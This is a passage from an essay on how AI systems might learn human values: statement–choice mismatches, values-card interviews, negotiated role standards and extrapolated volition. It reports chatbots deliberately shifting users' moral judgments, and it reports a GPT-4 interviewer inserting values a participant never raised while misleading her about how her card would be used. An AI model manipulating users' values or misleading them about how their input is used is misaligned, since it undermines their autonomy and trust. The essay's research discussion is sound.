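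Suppose the AI has only her statements, but asks her ten times and always gets the same answer. If the errors in her answers were independent, the probability would rise to 98%. But if she is repeating one ready-made account, the last nine answers add no information, and the probability should stay at 60%. An AI that repeats its questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, can therefore detect arbitrary answers but not a consistent confabulation. Statements and choices can also share errors, for instance if Ana keeps the flag only because she has told everyone that she reveres it.

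The developer also needs a way to estimate the error rates. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that use tasks with known goals to learn how people err. In a driving task, for example, researchers can assume that drivers don't want to hit obstacles, so a collision is evidence about a driver's skill, not about what the driver wants.

A moral equivalent is hard to find because nobody has an independent record of what Ana values. The closest is an experiment in which researchers introduce an influence, such as the order of two stories, and check whether people report it. But people are much better at reporting obvious and expected influences than trivial ones, so an error rate measured on one kind of question may be badly wrong for another.

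False beliefs cause a related problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers evaluators who judge an AI by what they believe it did, which may not be what it did. It shows mathematically when a developer who knows an evaluator's beliefs could recover the evaluator's values. This is possible if any two sets of values that would lead to the same feedback also imply the same rating of the AI's actual behavior. For example, a developer who didn't know that Royzman's students doubted the story's assurances might think they were condemning a harmless act.

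A mismatch between statements and choices can also come from how researchers measure the choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset who had said how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them before rating 29,347 AI answers. People who gave a quality higher priority didn't favor answers that scored higher on an automatic measure of it, but they favored answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. Some of them may have known that they wanted factual answers, and given higher ratings to answers that seemed factual in ways the automatic measure missed.

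Specific requests were more informative about specific features. For example, an answer's length had less influence on the choices of people who had asked for shorter answers, even if they had asked in a previous conversation. But personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11 points. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, so the researchers had little data on each person's tastes. None of this research measures how often people misreport their moral reasons, which is what an AI would most need to know in Ana's case.

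### Asking better questions

An interviewer can try to get better answers instead of correcting poor ones afterwards. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) think that people asked about their values tend to offer slogans, rules and goals. They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well. When you choose a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you need it to be open, but you may value being able to talk intimately there.

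The researchers recruited 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: whether a Christian girl should have an abortion, how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. It asked about similar choices they had made, stories from their own lives and people they admired. It summarized what mattered to each participant on a "values card", which the participant could correct. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card.

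Participants also read stories by GPT-4 about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

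A published transcript shows how much the interviewer can contribute. A participant answering the abortion question first says that abortion is murder and that the baby has a soul. When the chatbot asks about her own life, she recalls a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and says that her faith has matured since. GPT-4 then produces a "Religious Adherence" card about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. The card includes "feelings of loyalty and blessing", which she never brought up, and does not mention the baby.

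She objects that she can't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot assures her that the card won't guide conversations with all users, although the researchers were collecting the cards to build a shared guide for AI. She finally accepts the card, "but only with fellow Christians".

Klingefjord and colleagues think that interviews like this get past ideology to something more personal. But the baby's life may be what this woman values, and the card may be a more agreeable substitute. Her approval can't settle the matter, because people sincerely endorse reasons that others suggest to them, as McHugh's reluctant swimmer did. It would be more informative to have a different chatbot interview her a month later, and to test whether either card predicts her choices.

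The links between values have a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing other participants an equally convincing story about the opposite change. They hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so the study shows that people liked the process but doesn't show whether it produces a better AI.

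A newer experiment suggests that an interviewer can shift people's values without trying to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults give advice on three real dilemmas and fill in a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without making recommendations. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

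The conversations moved people's reported priorities towards personal interests, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. Compared with people who only read the text, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. A values card that a chatbot writes at the end of a conversation could therefore record a passing effect of that conversation. A simple precaution would be to wait a day before asking people to approve the card.

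The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgments, and the shifts lasted two weeks. Interviewers can still use counterarguments, since people can respond to the quality of an argument, as Paxton's participants did. But an interviewer that chooses which side to argue can also choose which way people's judgments move. Giving Ana the best arguments on both sides, and concrete cases in which her principle conflicts with her verdicts, would make it easier to separate her conclusion from the interviewer's.

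An AI could also learn from ordinary conversation instead of interviews, so that people don't have to justify anything. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a companion bot for a month and then showed them the values that an AI had inferred. These matched people's questionnaire answers only moderately, and the AI tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on an AI's explanation of who they are. A person who relies on it too much could adopt the AI's post-hoc reasons as her own.

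Interviews can reveal values people already hold, but they can also help create new ones. A question that reminds Ana that her grandfather's coffin was draped in the flag helps her notice something she already cared about. But if the question gives her a phrase she has never used and she likes the sound of it, she may have acquired a new value. She could be equally satisfied at the end of the interview in either case.

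### Agreeing on standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected should negotiate standards for each AI's role. This depends less on discovering what any one person values. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road whatever its passenger prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preference training already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

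They suggest that a good general assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what its user wants. It helps people make informed decisions when their options are hard to compare, leaves room for their values to change, and may refuse to harm others. If Ana asked such an assistant what to do with her old flag, it could describe the options and how other people might react to each. It wouldn't need to know whether disgust or patriotism made her condemn the woman in the story.

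Negotiators can still rationalize. A publisher that wants to stop an AI from imitating its books may talk about respect for authors when it is mainly worried about sales. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' partial answer is that reasons can justify what people do even if they didn't cause it. Other negotiators can assess whether authors deserve this protection without knowing the publisher's motive. This is an advantage over methods that depend on knowing what caused a judgment, but it only helps if people who would lose from a standard can object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might give more say to the people an AI could harm most directly.

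The proposal still requires learning what people value. An assistant has to find out what each user wants. Where negotiation takes too many resources, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept standards that people would agree to if asked, so someone has to use what is known about people's values to predict what they would agree to. Some existing methods, including Klingefjord's moral graph, try out parts of this research agenda, but nobody has shown that the whole process leads to standards that the people affected would accept.

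### Predicting what people would want if they knew more

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Klingefjord and colleagues quote his description of it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were improved in other ways. The AI would act on these wishes where different people's agreed.

In simple cases, it is common sense that an AI should act on what a person would want if they knew the facts. If Ana is about to drink spoiled milk, the AI should act on what she would want if she knew about the milk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI might also predict what people would come to want if they thought harder about their values. But they point out that values also change for reasons other than learning, such as drift, a new way of life, or adaptation to oppressive conditions, so people's later values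 may be no better informed than their earlier ones.

An AI's prediction of where Ana will end up may also depend on which of her views it starts from. Her principle that only harm makes an act wrong conflicts with her verdict on the flag. An AI that started from the principle would predict that she would drop the verdict. An AI that started from the verdict would predict that she would add a second principle about respect. Either change would make her views consistent, and she might be content with either. Which one she made could depend on the order in which she heard the arguments, as the order of two stories influenced which principle philosophers endorsed.

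Yudkowsky says that the AI should extrapolate our wishes in the way we would want, but then the method itself depends on what people want. Klingefjord and colleagues object that this approach treats people as black boxes, and prefer an explicit record of values that people can check. They also link one value to a wiser one, which is a modest form of extrapolation, and hope that a much more capable AI could one day propose further links for people to assess.

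Nobody can test a prediction about what Ana would want after unlimited reflection, but researchers could test one about a short period of reflection. An AI could predict what she would think of the flag after studying the best arguments on both sides for a week, and she could then study them and report her view. If people who started with views like hers heard the same arguments in a different order and reached different conclusions, the AI would have no single answer to predict.
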